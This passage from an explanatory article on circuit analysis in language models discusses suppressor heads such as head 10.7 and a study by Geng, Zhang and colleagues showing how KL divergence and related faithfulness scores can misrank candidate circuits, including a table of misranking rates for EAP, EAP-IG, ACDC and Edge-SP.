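The gates can still describe what goes into a suppressor. Head 10.7 suppresses "love" only when the model is predicting it and the word appears earlier in the text, so its inputs form an AND gate with a negative output. Corrupting either signal stops the suppression, so noising should find both. Restoring only one in a run that lacks both should have little effect. If two suppressors can each keep "love" from being the top prediction, they form an OR gate for that outcome, and corrupting one at a time would miss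 both. Chen and colleagues didn't test either case, but their combined procedure could.

### When the score picks the worse circuit

A better search won't help if the score then selects the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, using KL divergence, and then measured how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on another set. For a task about completing years, the second measure was instead how often the circuit gave a valid answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second measure.

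They first made the circuits themselves, by swapping components in and out of published ones. On four tasks in pretrained language models, KL divergence misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of these pairs when they replaced outside signals with signals from other prompts. With circuits from four automatic methods, the rates were higher:

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in answers when misranked |
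|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

Most of these mistakes made little difference. Replacing outside signals with zeros was far more damaging. With zeros, 53.4% of pairs were misranked among circuits made by swapping components on the year task, and the chosen circuit was worse by 26 percentage points on average.

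Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacements disturb the components inside the circuit, which still receive signals from outside it. They took 100 pairs that stayed misranked on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals to both circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that changing the surrounding signals can reverse a ranking, but not that a typical change would.

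Suppressing heads should be especially sensitive to such disturbance, because their output depends on what other components predict. If a circuit includes head 10.7 but only some of the heads that promote "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress than it does in the intact model. The study doesn't examine negative heads separately, so it can't show how much they contribute to misranking.

Answer agreement is also a poor test of whether a circuit includes the right suppressors. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 40% on each of 100 prompts. One circuit includes the suppressing heads and gives "Mary" 58% on 99 prompts, but only 45% on the last. Another omits them and gives "Mary" 95% every time. The first circuit is much closer to the model's probabilities, but it would rank as the worse circuit in the study because its answer differs from the model's on one prompt. Some misrankings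 could therefore be cases where KL divergence correctly favors a circuit that includes suppression. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that similar distributions and matching answers need not go together, and that a circuit can match the answers without recovering the mechanism.

They obtained similar results with the logit difference and with the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. They define both scores so that a larger margin always counts as better, even if it exceeds the model's own. Two of the three scores therefore improve when a circuit leaves out a head that lowers the right answer's logit, so agreement among the three provides little reassurance about negative components.

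### When a positive-only circuit is enough

Leaving out negative components is reasonable if the question is only what produces the answer. To learn where the logit of "Mary" comes from, a researcher needs the name movers and the heads that steer them, but not heads 10.7 and 11.10, which seldom change which name gets the higher logit. A circuit without the negative heads is smaller and easier to follow, and CPR is a suitable score for it.

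Such a circuit can't explain the model's confidence, though. In the toy model, the copier and helper explain where the answer comes from, but they predict a score of 4.5 when the model scores 3. The circuit would also poorly predict the effect of editing or removing a copying head, because the suppressors respond to that change. For those questions, the 150% is an error, and the analysis must include the suppressor.

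Whether a component counts as positive also depends on the outcome in question. A positive-only circuit for "Apple" on the iPhone prompts would include heads 10.7 and 11.10, because they lower the rival "Google", but a positive-only circuit for "Mary" would exclude them.
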